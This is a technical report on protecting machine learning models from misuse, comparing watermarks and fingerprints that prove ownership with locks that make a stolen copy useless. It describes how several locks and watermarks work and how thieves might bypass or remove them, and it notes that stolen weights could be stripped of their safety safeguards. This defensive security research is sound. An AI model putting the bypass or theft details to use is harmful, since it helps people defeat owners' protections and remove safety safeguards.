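# Reactive and proactive defences for machine learning models: proving misuse afterwards or preventing it

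## Stolen models and the two kinds of defence

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but copying a finished model costs very little. Researchers first hid an owner's signature inside a neural network in 2017, and research on trained models as intellectual property has since grown into a field with two kinds of defence. Reactive defences help an owner prove, after someone has misused a model, that the model is theirs. Proactive defences try to stop an unauthorised person from getting any use out of the model.

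### What there is to steal

Nearly all of this research concerns neural networks. A neural network is a function, *y* = Φ(*x*; *θ*), that takes an input *x*, such as a picture or a piece of text, and returns an output *y*. The architecture, Φ, specifies the number and type of layers and how they connect. The weights, *θ*, are the network's adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts *θ* in small steps to reduce the average error. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on different data, usually in smaller steps. Honest users fine-tune a model to adapt it to a new task, while thieves do it to remove whatever the owner hid in the weights.

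Most researchers regard the weights as the thing to protect. Lederer, Mayer and Rauber (2023) give the usual reason in their survey of 36 schemes, *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*: the costly data, expertise and computing time all go into the weights, while the architecture is often a standard published one. This doesn't hold for a company that designed its own architecture, so a few schemes hide the layout instead. Researchers also disagree about which weights matter. Some encrypt the last layers as the most valuable, while others argue for the first layers, which pick out the useful features of the input.

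Keeping a model's weights and architecture secret does not fully protect it, because its answers reveal much of what it can do. In distillation, someone trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). This is a common way to turn a large model into a small one that is cheaper to run. Model extraction is distillation without the consent of the teacher's owner.

A person with white-box access to a model can inspect its weights. A person with black-box access can only send inputs and look at the outputs, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Researchers apply both terms to the misuser and to the owner who investigates, and the two often have different access. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, assume such a mismatch. The thief holds the weights and runs them behind a public API, while the judge who has to decide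 who owns the model can only query that API.

Some defences use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, TEE-level protection is not enough for highly sensitive national security settings.

### How a model gets into the wrong hands

Lederer and colleagues distinguish two situations. In the one they call "legal copy", the misuser obtained the model legitimately. The owner published it under a restrictive licence or sold it, and the recipient passes it on in breach of the terms, for instance by running a paid service with it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, describe two cases of roughly this kind. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called miqu to the public repository Hugging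 Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, made public by an employee of a business partner that had been given early access. Also in 2024, the team behind Llama3-V admitted that they had derived it from the openly released MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, and withdrew it.

In what Lederer and colleagues call an "illegal copy", the owner never hands over the model. A customer who pays per query collects enough answers to train a substitute, then sells access to it. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, three US security agencies issued an advisory in September 2026 that accused China-based companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, but also recognised distillation as a legitimate technique. The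 labels "legal" and "illegal" describe only how the misuser got the model. Lederer and colleagues regard the later use as illegal in both situations.

Neither situation covers outright theft of the weights. The attacker in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) has already broken into a server that runs the model and can read the unencrypted weights, but has no physical access to the building, so the weights have to leave over the server's own network. The attacker needs all of them, because part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The *International AI Safety Report* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of this kind as of December 2025. The miqu leak is consistent with that finding if it counts as a breach by a partner who had the file legitimately, which seems the natural reading. A theft would also do more than commercial harm. Many of the safeguards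 against dangerous uses are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the model.

How a model is misused affects which defences can work. A licensee who breaks the terms and a thief both have the owner's actual weights, along with anything the owner hid in them. A customer who distils the model has only its answers, and most of the hidden marks that Lederer and colleagues surveyed do not reliably carry over to a new model trained on those answers.

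### When a defence takes effect

Lederer and colleagues define reactive methods as those that respond to a threat event, and proactive methods as those the defender uses to prevent one. Ownership verification, which tests a suspect model for evidence that it comes from the owner's, is reactive. Access control, which lets only authorised users get useful results, is proactive. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also separates methods by whether they act before or after the infringement.

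The older terms "passive" and "active" mean much the same as "reactive" and "proactive". *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "passive verification", which establishes copyright after piracy, from "active authorization control", which manages use to prevent piracy. *Turn Passive to Active* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same pair and describes the passive methods as reactive.

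All these definitions classify a defence by when it takes effect, not by when the owner builds it. A watermark is a signal that the owner deliberately puts into a model in order to find it there later. It is a reactive defence, even though the owner has to add it before release, sometimes during the original training. A watermarked model works as well for a thief as for a paying customer, and the watermark helps only once the owner finds a suspect model, tests it for the mark and shows somebody the result. A watermark is like the frame number on a bicycle, whereas a proactive defence is like a chain around the wheel.

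A model lock is a proactive defence. The owner alters the model so that it works properly only with a secret key, a specially marked input or a particular device, and everyone else gets poor answers even from a complete copy. Other proactive defences need no key. Lederer and colleagues include among these a scheme by Szentannai and co-workers that splits neurons so that the model gives the same answers as before, but small changes to its weights drastically alter its predictions. Anyone can run such a model, but they cannot fine-tune it for their own purposes.

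Surveys sometimes disagree about where a scheme belongs. DeepMarks writes a different string of bits into the weights of each customer's copy, so that the owner can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it. Lederer and colleagues class DeepMarks as reactive. *Turn Passive to Active* lists what is evidently the same scheme as active and credits it with authorisation control. The reactive label suits it better, since the mark can at most deter a customer from leaking the model and can't stop the next person from running it.

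One mechanism can also both prevent misuse and help prove it. Fan and co-workers add "passport" layers to a network, which ruin its accuracy unless the user supplies a secret passport. This restricts unauthorised use, but according to Lederer and colleagues, its main purpose was to strengthen a claim of ownership, because a rival who forges a watermark still cannot make the model perform well without the passport.

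### What "fingerprint" means

"Fingerprint" is the most confusing term in this literature because it has two meanings. Lederer and colleagues use it as it is used in image and music protection, for a mark that identifies the recipient of a copy. They note that it can also mean a property the object already has, as in browser fingerprinting. Jiang and colleagues use this second meaning, in which fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, does not alter the model. *AdaptPrint* (2026) does the same for language models. IPGuard applies this kind of fingerprinting to image classifiers. The owner finds inputs close to the boundary where the classifier switches from one label to another, and records the labels it assigns to them. Two independently trained classifiers are unlikely to have that boundary in the same place, so a suspect model that gives most of these inputs the same labels is probably a copy.

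Researchers on large language models then widened the term "fingerprint". Xu and colleagues observe that it once referred only to methods that leave the model unchanged, but that authors increasingly use it for inserted marks as well. They accept the wider use and call the two kinds "intrinsic" and "invasive" fingerprints. A single method can therefore have two names. Instructional Fingerprinting fine-tunes a model on secret pairs of instructions and responses, so that the owner can later send one of the instructions and check for the paired response. *SEAL* (2025) calls this a model watermark, while *iSeal* calls it a "proactive fingerprint".

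"Proactive" has a special meaning when it describes a fingerprint. Xiong and colleagues call a fingerprint proactive if the owner injects it during training, and passive if the owner extracts it from a finished model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) also sorts methods by whether the owner modifies the model, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) still uses the terms this way. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two kinds "active" and "passive". The distinction matters because anyone who can query a model can extract a natural feature from it and then claim the model as their own. But a proactive fingerprint does not hinder a thief, and it is a reactive defence by the definitions of Lederer and colleagues.

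A third meaning appears in research on cyberattacks. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) try to identify the model driving an attack on a computer system. They call fingerprinting active when the investigator can query the model and passive when the investigator can only watch its outputs.

From here on, this report uses three terms for reactive defences. A fingerprint is a distinguishing feature that a model already has. A watermark is any signal that the owner inserts, even if its inventors call it something else, and a user-specific mark is a watermark that differs from customer to customer.

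### How to judge a defence

Authors list many criteria, sometimes a dozen or more, with overlapping names. Four matter most, and they change with the kind of defence, as Jiang and colleagues point out for fidelity and reliability.

| Yardstick | Watermarks and fingerprints | Model locks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | The marked model performs as well as the original (a fingerprint changes nothing) | Authorised users get the original performance |
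| Robustness | The evidence survives fine-tuning, compression and deliberate attempts at removal | Fine-tuning or tampering does not bring back performance without the key |
| Reliability | The test recognises copies and clears unrelated models | The lock tells authorised users from everyone else |
| Cost | The work of embedding a mark and of running the test | Extra time on every use, and the handling of keys |

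Evaluating a lock also requires measuring how well the model performs without the key. Lin and co-workers, who scramble the positions of a model's weights, aimed to reduce accuracy by 20 percentage points, which they considered enough to make the model useless. Whether it is enough depends on the task and on what the thief could get elsewhere.

Papers define "reliability" in terms of opposite errors. Lederer and colleagues call a test reliable if it rarely misses a real copy, and use "integrity" for rarely accusing an innocent model. Xu and colleagues use "reliability" for the latter. Here the word covers both, because both errors matter to an owner who may end up in court.

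A claim that a defence is robust is of little use unless it specifies the kind of attacker. The 2020 survey by Xue and colleagues sorted attacks into three levels. It rated existing methods as resistant to ordinary modification such as fine-tuning and compression, partly resistant to attempts to remove a mark or evade the test, and not resistant to the strongest attacks, which include forging a rival mark and pooling several customers' copies. There was even less evidence for locks in 2023, when Lederer and colleagues found that mostly only a scheme's inventors had tested it.

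A watermark takes extra work only when the owner embeds it and on the rare occasions when they test for it, while a lock can slow down every prediction. One scheme keeps part of a network encrypted even while it computes, but its designers had to leave the rest unencrypted because the encrypted computation was so slow. Locks also need someone to issue and revoke keys, and Lederer and colleagues found that most proposals for locks do not discuss this. The criteria for judging a defence can also conflict, and most watermarking methods lose some fidelity to gain robustness.

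### The disputed claim

Lederer and colleagues rank access control above ownership verification. They call ownership verification "a weak form of protection" because the owner must already know of the misuse, or suspect it, and then get some form of access to the suspect model. Access control, in their view, may prevent the misuse altogether by making the model useless to unauthorised users. Xue and colleagues had ranked the two in the same order in 2020. How far the ranking holds depends on how owners find out about misuse, and on whether access control still works once the thief has the weights and plenty of time.

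## The case for prevention, and how a model is locked to its authorised users

An owner who relies on a watermark can do nothing until they suspect a particular model, and plenty of misuse gives no grounds for suspicion. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) list examples in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*: a thief can use a stolen model in their own business, reconstruct private training data from it, or use it to design inputs that fool other copies. Suspicion alone doesn't help much either, since a company that runs a stolen model only for its own staff will not let the owner inspect or query it.

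The thief can also keep using the model while the owner investigates. Pei, Liu and Liu (2026) object in *LymphNode* that a thief can deploy a watermarked model and make money from it however good the owner's proof is. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ModelLock* that proof of ownership does not prevent a thief from using the model to produce fake or toxic content, or from cheaply fine-tuning it for another task.

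All these objections arise because a watermarked model works equally well for anyone who runs it. If a model is locked and the lock holds, the owner does not need to detect the theft or identify the thief, because the stolen file is useless without the secret.

### The kind of protection and the quality of the lock

That argument concerns the kind of protection a lock offers, so experiments don't bear on it. A perfect lock would stop a thief from using the model, whereas even a perfect watermark, which nobody could remove or forge, would leave the thief with a working model until the owner found out. How close any real lock comes to perfect is an empirical question, but papers on locks tend to confuse it with the question of what locks are for. Gao and colleagues, for example, give a table in which watermarks and fingerprints can verify ownership but cannot "deactivate" a model, while their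 own lock can do both, and they conclude that the lock is more secure. But the table compares the methods' purposes, not how well they work. A lock that a competent thief could easily open would still be listed as able to deactivate a model, though it would protect the owner less than a good watermark. Lederer and colleagues are more careful, and write only that access control "may" prevent illegal use.

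The argument also holds only if the person misusing the model doesn't have the key. Someone who copies a file from a server may well not have it, but a paying customer does, and can pass it on along with the model in breach of the licence. A key would have prevented the miqu leak only if the employee responsible could not have copied it. This is one reason many designers keep the key in hardware.

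Lederer and colleagues also note that a thief can often detect a lock trivially, because the stolen model performs badly. The thief then knows there is a protection to defeat, whereas a watermark may go unnoticed. If the thief defeats the lock, the owner has neither a working lock nor a watermark, and still doesn't know about the theft.

### Key-dependent neurons

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*. A common choice of *f* is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In 2020 Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava put a lock at exactly this point, in a design called the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN). Some of the neurons get a secret key bit *k*, either 0 or 1, and their output becomes

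*f*( (−1)^*k* × Σ *wᵢxᵢ* )

where the *xᵢ* are the neuron's inputs and the *wᵢ* its weights. A bit of 0 leaves the weighted sum as it is, and a bit of 1 reverses its sign. Suppose the sum is 2.3 and the right bit is 0. With the right key, the neuron outputs 2.3. With the wrong bit, the sum becomes −2.3 and ReLU turns it into 0. The mistake also works the other way: a sum of −2.3, which ought to give 0, gives 2.3. One wrong neuron makes little difference, but many of them feed wrong numbers into every later layer.

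As *RBNN* (2021) notes, HPNN's owner must know the key during training. The training algorithm adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, and in a locked neuron that effect contains the same factor of (−1)^*k*, so the weights adapt to the key. The key hides which neurons have a bit of 1. Reversing the sign of a weighted sum is the same as reversing the sign of every weight in it, so a thief who knew which neurons these were could flip the signs of their weights and be left with an ordinary network.

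The owner can then distribute the weights openly, while the key stays in trusted hardware such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores keys where software on the machine cannot read them. According to Lederer and colleagues, HPNN's inventors chose this approach because encrypting the whole network would make predictions too slow for uses that need near-instant answers. They found no loss of accuracy for users with the key.

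### Encrypted weights

Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, did encrypt every weight, in four steps.

1. The owner trains the model in the ordinary way and chooses a master key.
2. A key schedule, which is a procedure for stretching one key into many, produces a separate key *kᵢ* for each weight *wᵢ*.
3. The owner writes each weight in binary, flips the digits wherever *kᵢ* has a 1 (an exclusive-or, written ⊕), and looks up the result in a fixed substitution table called an S-box. The locked weight is *w′ᵢ* = S[*wᵢ* ⊕ *kᵢ*].
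4. With every query the user supplies the master key, and the software regenerates the *kᵢ* and reverses the process: *wᵢ* = S⁻¹[*w′ᵢ*] ⊕ *kᵢ*.

Alam and colleagues took the substitution table and the key schedule from AES, a widely used cipher. They tried 100 random wrong keys on each model, and on average the models did no better than guessing. They assume the attacker knows the architecture and every encrypted weight and lacks only the master key, which is stored in a TPM if the model runs on a customer's device.

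The fourth step distinguishes Deep-Lock from an ordinary software licence. A program with a product key checks the key once, and the unlocked program then stays in memory, where somebody can copy it. Deep-Lock repeats the decryption for each query, which slows the model down. The slowdown was small for the two smaller networks that Alam and colleagues tested and larger for the biggest, which has 1.25 million weights, far fewer than a large language model has. Pei and colleagues consider the method too slow for real-time use on edge devices (phones, cameras and other machines outside a data centre).

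### Secretly transformed inputs

Other locks leave the weights readable but require the user to prepare each input in a secret way. Chen and Wu's scheme, as Lederer and colleagues describe it, makes a tiny calculated change to each input so that the model answers correctly, the reverse of an adversarial example, where such a change makes a model answer wrongly. A small transformation module calculates the change. The owner trains it together with the main model, so that the main model does badly on inputs that have not gone through the module. Only the module has to stay secret, and Chen and Wu meant it to run in a TPM.

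AprilPyone and Kiya lock a model without a module. They cut each image into square blocks of *M* by *M* pixels and write out each block as a list of 3 × *M* × *M* numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. They use a key to generate one permutation, reorder every block's list with it, and put the image back together. They train the model only on these shuffled images, and an authorised user shuffles each new image with the same key. The number of possible permutations is (3*M*²)!, which is about 479 million for blocks of 2 by 2 pixels and about 10⁶¹ for blocks of 4 by 4. A thief might not have to try them all, though. AprilPyone and Kiya mention that someone could gradually improve a guessed key by watching the model's accuracy, and they leave that problem for later work.

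Gao and colleagues use a text prompt as the key. Their lock protects a public model that its owner has fine-tuned on private data. The owner picks a prompt, such as "with oil pastel", and has an image generator redraw 95% of the private training images in that style, keeping the correct labels. The other 5% stay as they were, but the owner gives them a wrong label. Fine-tuning then minimises the sum of two errors:

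𝔼[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*′)] + 𝔼[*L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*)]

Here *L* measures how far the model's answer *f* is from the label. The first term locks the model by pairing an ordinary image *x* with a wrong label *y*′, and the second teaches it the task by pairing a redrawn image *x*′ with its correct label *y*. Averaged over five image collections and four pre-trained models, the locked models got 5.72% of ordinary images right and 92.28% of images redrawn with the right prompt. Without the lock, the same models got 93.94% right.

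The result was much less clear-cut for chest X-rays. Gao and colleagues scored the diagnoses with AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The lock reduced one model's score from 0.840 to 0.702, and they regard it as effective. Without the prompt, the model would still have some diagnostic value.

### Passport layers

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, put the lock between the layers of the network. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights over an image, and each grid produces its own map of numbers, or channel. A passport layer comes next and rescales each channel *X*:

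*O* = *γX* + *β*

Many ordinary networks have layers like this, with *γ* and *β* stored in the model file. In Fan and colleagues' version the software computes them each time from the layer's own weights *W* and two secret arrays, the passports:

*γ* = Avg(*W* \* *P*_γ),  *β* = Avg(*W* \* *P*_β)

The asterisk stands for the same sliding operation, and Avg takes the mean of the result. The right passports reproduce the scale and shift that the owner used to train the network. Random passports give the wrong scale and shift in every protected layer, and accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

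Only one of the three versions of Fan and colleagues' protection is proactive, although they describe the protection as "proactive, rather than reactive". In that version, the owner gives each user the passports along with the model, which works badly without them. The other two are reactive, because the owner distributes a model that works for anybody and keeps the passports in case of a dispute.

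### Limiting where a model works

A key limits who can use a model. *Say No to Freeloader* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from limiting where the model can be used, meaning the kind of data, or domain, it works on. Data from two domains can look different even when the task is the same. For example, a maker of medical scanners might want its diagnostic model to work on images from its own machines but not on those from a competitor's.

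An earlier method, non-transferable learning, does this in training. The owner needs examples from an authorised domain and an unauthorised one. Training lowers the model's error on the authorised examples as usual, but it also degrades performance on the unauthorised ones and pushes apart the internal features that the model computes for the two domains. The measure of how far apart they are is the maximum mean discrepancy,

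*D* = ‖ mean of φ(*z*) over authorised examples − mean of φ(*z*) over unauthorised examples ‖

where *z* is an example's features and φ converts them into a form in which a difference between the two distributions shows up as a difference between the averages. Developers who want a model to transfer well to new data make *D* small. Here the owner makes it large, so that the final layers, which have learned to read authorised features, get little that they can use from anything else.

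Wang and colleagues see two faults in this approach. It works with a limited sample and ignores outliers, so the model may still work on some unauthorised data. *D* also ignores which class an example belongs to, which slightly lowers accuracy on the authorised domain. Their method separates the content of an image from its style. The style is the mean *μ* and spread *σ* of the features, and the content is what remains after removing them, (*f* − *μ*)/*σ*. They combine the content of unauthorised images with the style of authorised ones and train the model to fail on these hybrids as well as on the unauthorised images. A second version is for owners who don't know in advance which domain a thief will try.

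Neither method uses a key, so there is nothing to hand out or leak. But a thief with the same kind of data as the owner gets the model's full performance. The model may be useless to a thief in a different market, but it will work for a direct competitor.

### Tying the secret to a machine

A customer can copy and share a key, a prompt or a passport, so some designers derive the secret from the hardware with a physically unclonable function (PUF). Tiny manufacturing variations make each chip respond differently to the same electrical signal, and a manufacturer cannot deliberately make a second chip that responds the same way. *RBNN* takes its PUF from ordinary memory chips, because cheaper phones are unlikely to have the secure storage that HPNN requires. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) also needs no trusted hardware, and it can lock a model to a family of devices,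 one type of device or a single machine. Some of its locks are "soft", meaning that the model still runs elsewhere but much worse.

*Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the PUF with the backdoor, a technique from attacks on machine learning. An attacker trains a model to react to a hidden trigger, for example by giving a wrong answer whenever a certain sticker appears in a picture. In *Authority Backdoor*, the model gives right answers only when the trigger is present. The trigger is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels derived from the authorised machine's PUF.

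The training set has two parts. Images with the patch keep their true labels, and images without it get a random label that is always wrong. The loss for a batch of *N* images is

*L* = (1/*N*) [ Σ CE(*f*(*x*), *y*_true) + *λ* Σ CE(*f*(*x*), *y*_random) ]

The first sum covers images with the patch and the second covers those without it. CE, the cross-entropy, is large when the model gives the label a low probability, and *λ* sets how heavily the locking part counts. For a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.13% with the patch and 6.02% without it, against 94.23% for an unprotected model. The 6.02% is below the 10% expected from guessing because the training steers the model away from the correct label. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Authorised accuracy fell from 76.35% to 69.90%, and unauthorised accuracy was 13.74%, far above the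 1% expected from guessing.

Yang and colleagues assume a strong thief, who has a complete copy of the model file and may know it is locked, but doesn't have the machine that produces the patch. The defence also depends on the thief never seeing an authorised input, because the patch is small and apparently the same on every image.

The basic version wasn't enough even on those terms, because a search for a substitute patch recovered nearly all the accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues responded with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to every training image and has the finished model answer by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. If the leading answer gets a large enough share of the vote, provably no change to the input below a certain size will alter it, so a small substitute patch stops working. On CIFAR-10 the hardened lock lowered authorised users' accuracy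 by nearly 16 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, a hardened ResNet-18 gave authorised users 18.52% accuracy and unauthorised users 12.18%, so the lock made little difference between them. Yang and colleagues describe the hardened model as keeping "high utility", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

### Denying by default

Pei and colleagues' LymphNode adds a plug-in to a finished model that corrupts its internal calculations for any input that lacks a credential. The owner ranks the channels in a layer by how sensitive the model's error is to their weights, and selects the top share. The owner then uses optimisation to search for the one fixed noise pattern that does the most damage when added to those channels. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding noise to 20% of the channels gave little protection, as unauthorised accuracy was still 88.6%. It was 36.4% with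 noise in 40% of the channels and 13.6% with noise in 60%. Authorised accuracy was 94.5% throughout.

The credential is a string of 32 secret bits, which the plug-in reads from 32 positions in the output of the network's first layer. At each position it takes the absolute value, multiplies it by 64 and rounds down. An odd result counts as 1 and an even one as 0. For example, 0.30 gives 19.2, which rounds down to 19 and counts as 1, while 0.32 gives 20.48, which rounds down to 20 and counts as 0. Because such small differences can flip a bit, the authorised user's software can search for an invisible change to the picture that sets all 32 correctly. Generating a thousand credentials takes less than two seconds. If all the bits match, the plug-in adds the inverse of the noise and the model works normally.

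An ordinary image matches by chance with probability 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion, if each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the others. This figure covers only accidental matches, not a thief who learns the key or removes the plug-in from the model.

Pei and colleagues rule out that kind of thief in their main scenario. Their attacker knows the architecture and the general method, but can only send queries and read the probabilities the model returns. The attacker doesn't have the key, can't read the machine's memory or the outputs of inner layers, and can't compute how the error responds to changes in the model. A trusted operator runs the model in an environment that prevents tampering. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to rewrite the model's parameters could in theory find the plug-in and bypass it.

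As designed, LymphNode protects a model on a customer's premises against people who can use it but not open its file. The argument for prevention, however, began with a thief who has the file. Yang and colleagues' design is meant to stop that thief, as are HPNN and Deep-Lock, as long as the thief cannot get the key. People who claim that locks are stronger than watermarks rarely specify which situation they mean.

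### What a lock costs the owner and the honest user

Several of these designs have results for the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 images. The setups differ in detail, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Lock | Accuracy with the secret | Accuracy without it | Authorised user's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secret shuffling, blocks of 2 × 2 pixels | 94.70% | 34.39% | 0.75 points |
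| Secret shuffling, blocks of 8 × 8 pixels | 86.98% | 15.70% | 8.47 points |
| Passport layers | 94.62% | about 10% | 0.23 points |
| Device-bound patch | 94.13% | 6.02% | 0.10 points |
| Device-bound patch, hardened | 78.48% | 14.34% | 15.75 points |
| Default-deny plug-in, 60% of channels | 94.5% | 13.6% | none reported |

Most of the locks barely reduce accuracy for authorised users until the designer strengthens them. Larger blocks make the shuffling harder to guess and lower the accuracy available without the key, but they also destroy more of the detail the classifier needs. ResNet-18 has only about 11 million weights and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so the losses may not stay this small for a large language model.

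The second drawback is extra computation, either during training or on every query. A lock that the owner trains into the model usually runs fast but requires extra training and the original data. With the version of the passport scheme that works as a lock, the smaller networks took 18% to 27% longer to train. Shuffling does not noticeably slow the model in use, but the owner has to train it on shuffled images from the start. Pei and colleagues point out that an owner may no longer have the training data, or that privacy law may restrict its use. Deep-Lock requires neither retraining nor data, but it adds computation to every query the user makes.

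LymphNode largely avoids this choice, because the owner can set up the plug-in with 50 to 100 sample images, fewer than 1% of the training set, and can even use public images in place of the private ones. The protection weakens as the sample images differ more from the model's training images. With noise designed on CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between authorised and unauthorised users was up to 83 points for a CIFAR-10 model and 71 for a CIFAR-100 model, but only 51 for a model of STL-10, whose images are larger and whose classes are different. The plug-in also slowed a single prediction by ResNet-18 from 1.70 to 2.74 milliseconds and cut the number of images processed per second in large batches by 15%. The extra millisecond hardly matters when analysing 30 video frames a second, the example that Pei and colleagues give. Passport layers slow predictions by about 10%. Gao and colleagues' lock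 needs an image generator to redraw every picture that an authorised user submits, and they concede that it is a poor fit for tasks that are sensitive to changes in the input, such as detecting edited photographs.

The runtime overhead of many other designs is unknown. Of the eleven access control schemes that Lederer and colleagues tabulate, nearly all have evidence that the model stays accurate for authorised users, but only four have evidence on speed.

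A lock can also shut out authorised users. LymphNode's credential depends on very fine differences in the picture, which JPEG compression removes. Pei and colleagues needed the user's software to refine the credential in repeated rounds so that it would survive. At JPEG quality 80, 15.6% of credentials worked after ten rounds and 99.8% after fifty. At quality 60, only 85.6% worked after fifty rounds, so about one authorised picture in seven would have got a useless answer. Rounding a model's numbers to eight bits, a common way to make it smaller and faster, may also destroy the credentials.

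Somebody also has to manage the keys, which most proposals ignore. Lederer and colleagues think this matters a great deal because the locked models usually sit on customers' own machines. Of the 17 schemes that Xue and colleagues list in *Turn Passive to Active*, nine distinguish authorised users from everyone else but not from one another. If all customers share one secret, the owner can't tell who leaked it, and can't cut off one customer without changing the secret for all of them. To change the secret in Deep-Lock, the owner encrypts the weights again under a new master key and sends out new files. With AprilPyone and Kiya's shuffling, the owner has to train the model again. In either case, the old file and the old key still work together for anyone who kept both. With LymphNode, the owner sends keys to the operator over a separate secure channel and the operator hands them out to users,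 so the owner depends on the operator being careful.

Binding the model to a machine removes the key that a customer could pass on, but it can require training more copies. Yang and colleagues train the patch of one machine into the model, so each customer needs a separately trained copy, and a customer whose machine breaks down needs another. The owner could avoid retraining after a breakdown by storing the patch and installing it on the new machine, but then the patch would be an ordinary secret that people can copy. *RBNN* is more practical because the owner issues each user a key that works only with the PUF of that user's device.

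## The case for proof of ownership, and how a suspect model is tested

Locking a model burdens its owner and honest users even if nobody steals it. Proving ownership adds little burden until somebody does, and many researchers doubt that owners can prevent theft anyway.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, conclude that owners must be able to trace leaked models and claim them. They agree that preventing theft would be ideal, but don't think it is possible, because an owner exposes a model both by handing over the file and by selling its answers. About 60% of providers protect the files with licences or encryption, but Sun and colleagues think determined attackers can still get past these protections. Defences against model extraction also lag behind the attacks. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, add that nobody can stop every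 form of theft without making the model less accurate for legitimate users, because someone extracting a model can make their queries look like ordinary ones.

This argument shows that owners need a defence that still helps after a theft. It doesn't show that proof of ownership protects them better than a lock, because the designers of locks also expect the file to leak and try to make it useless to the thief. The argument counts against locks only if a thief who has the file can also break the lock, which experiments have to test.

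Supporters also point out that with verification, honest users don't have to manage a key or wait longer for answers. The advantage is smaller for accuracy. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested seven watermarking methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that the marked models were 0.9 to 2.7 points less accurate than unmarked ones. Several of the locks in the table above reduce accuracy for authorised users by less than that, though the setups differ.

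The case for proof of ownership is strongest for openly released weights. The owner of an open model wants anybody to be able to download and run it, so requiring a secret key would defeat the purpose. But Xu and colleagues observe that it is not unusual for people to change such a model slightly and redistribute it in breach of its licence. Others claim to have trained the model themselves, as Wang, Ma and colleagues note in *Ghost in the Transformer*. The owner can then do little except show where the model came from. The prospect of proof may also deter some thieves, depending on how likely they think the owner is to notice.

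### What the owner prepares and what they check

Sun and colleagues divide the work into two stages. In the construction stage, the owner chooses a secret key and the message it should extract from the model. In the verification stage, the owner applies the same key to the suspect model and compares the result with the message. A copy should give nearly the same message, while an independently trained model should not. The main methods differ in what they use as the key and how much access the owner needs.

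| Method | What the owner keeps | What the owner compares | Access to the suspect model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark in the weights | A secret table of random numbers | A string of bits | White-box |
| Trigger set | Odd inputs with secret labels | The labels the model gives | Black-box |
| Boundary fingerprint | Inputs close to the decision boundary | The labels the model gives | Black-box |
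| Dataset inference | The private training data | How far inputs lie from the boundary | Either |
| Weight fingerprint | The original weights | Patterns in the two sets of weights | White-box |

### A watermark in the weights

*Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first watermark for neural networks, a string of bits written into one layer of an image classifier. The layer had 64 filters, or small grids of weights. A thief can reorder the filters without changing what the network does, as long as they reorder the next layer to match. Uchida and colleagues therefore averaged the filters together, which gave 576 averaged weights, *w*₁ to *w*₅₇₆, that don't depend on the order.

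The key is a table *X* of random numbers, with a row for each bit and a column for each averaged weight. To read bit *j*, the owner multiplies every averaged weight by the matching number in row *j* and adds up the results:

*bⱼ* = 1 if Σ *Xⱼᵢwᵢ* ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

In an ordinary network these sums come out positive or negative at random, so the owner has to steer them. Uchida and colleagues added a penalty, *R*, to the ordinary training error, *E*₀:

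*E*(*w*) = *E*₀(*w*) + *λR*(*w*)

*R*(*w*) = −Σ [ *bⱼ* log *yⱼ* + (1 − *bⱼ*) log(1 − *yⱼ*) ],  where *yⱼ* = σ(Σ *Xⱼᵢwᵢ*)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *λ*, set to 0.01, scales the penalty. Suppose the owner wants a bit to be 1 and its sum is −0.4. Then *y* is 0.40 and the bit adds 0.91 to the penalty. If training pushes the sum up to 3, *y* rises to 0.95 and the bit adds only 0.05. Training keeps the key fixed and adjusts the weights until they give the right bits.

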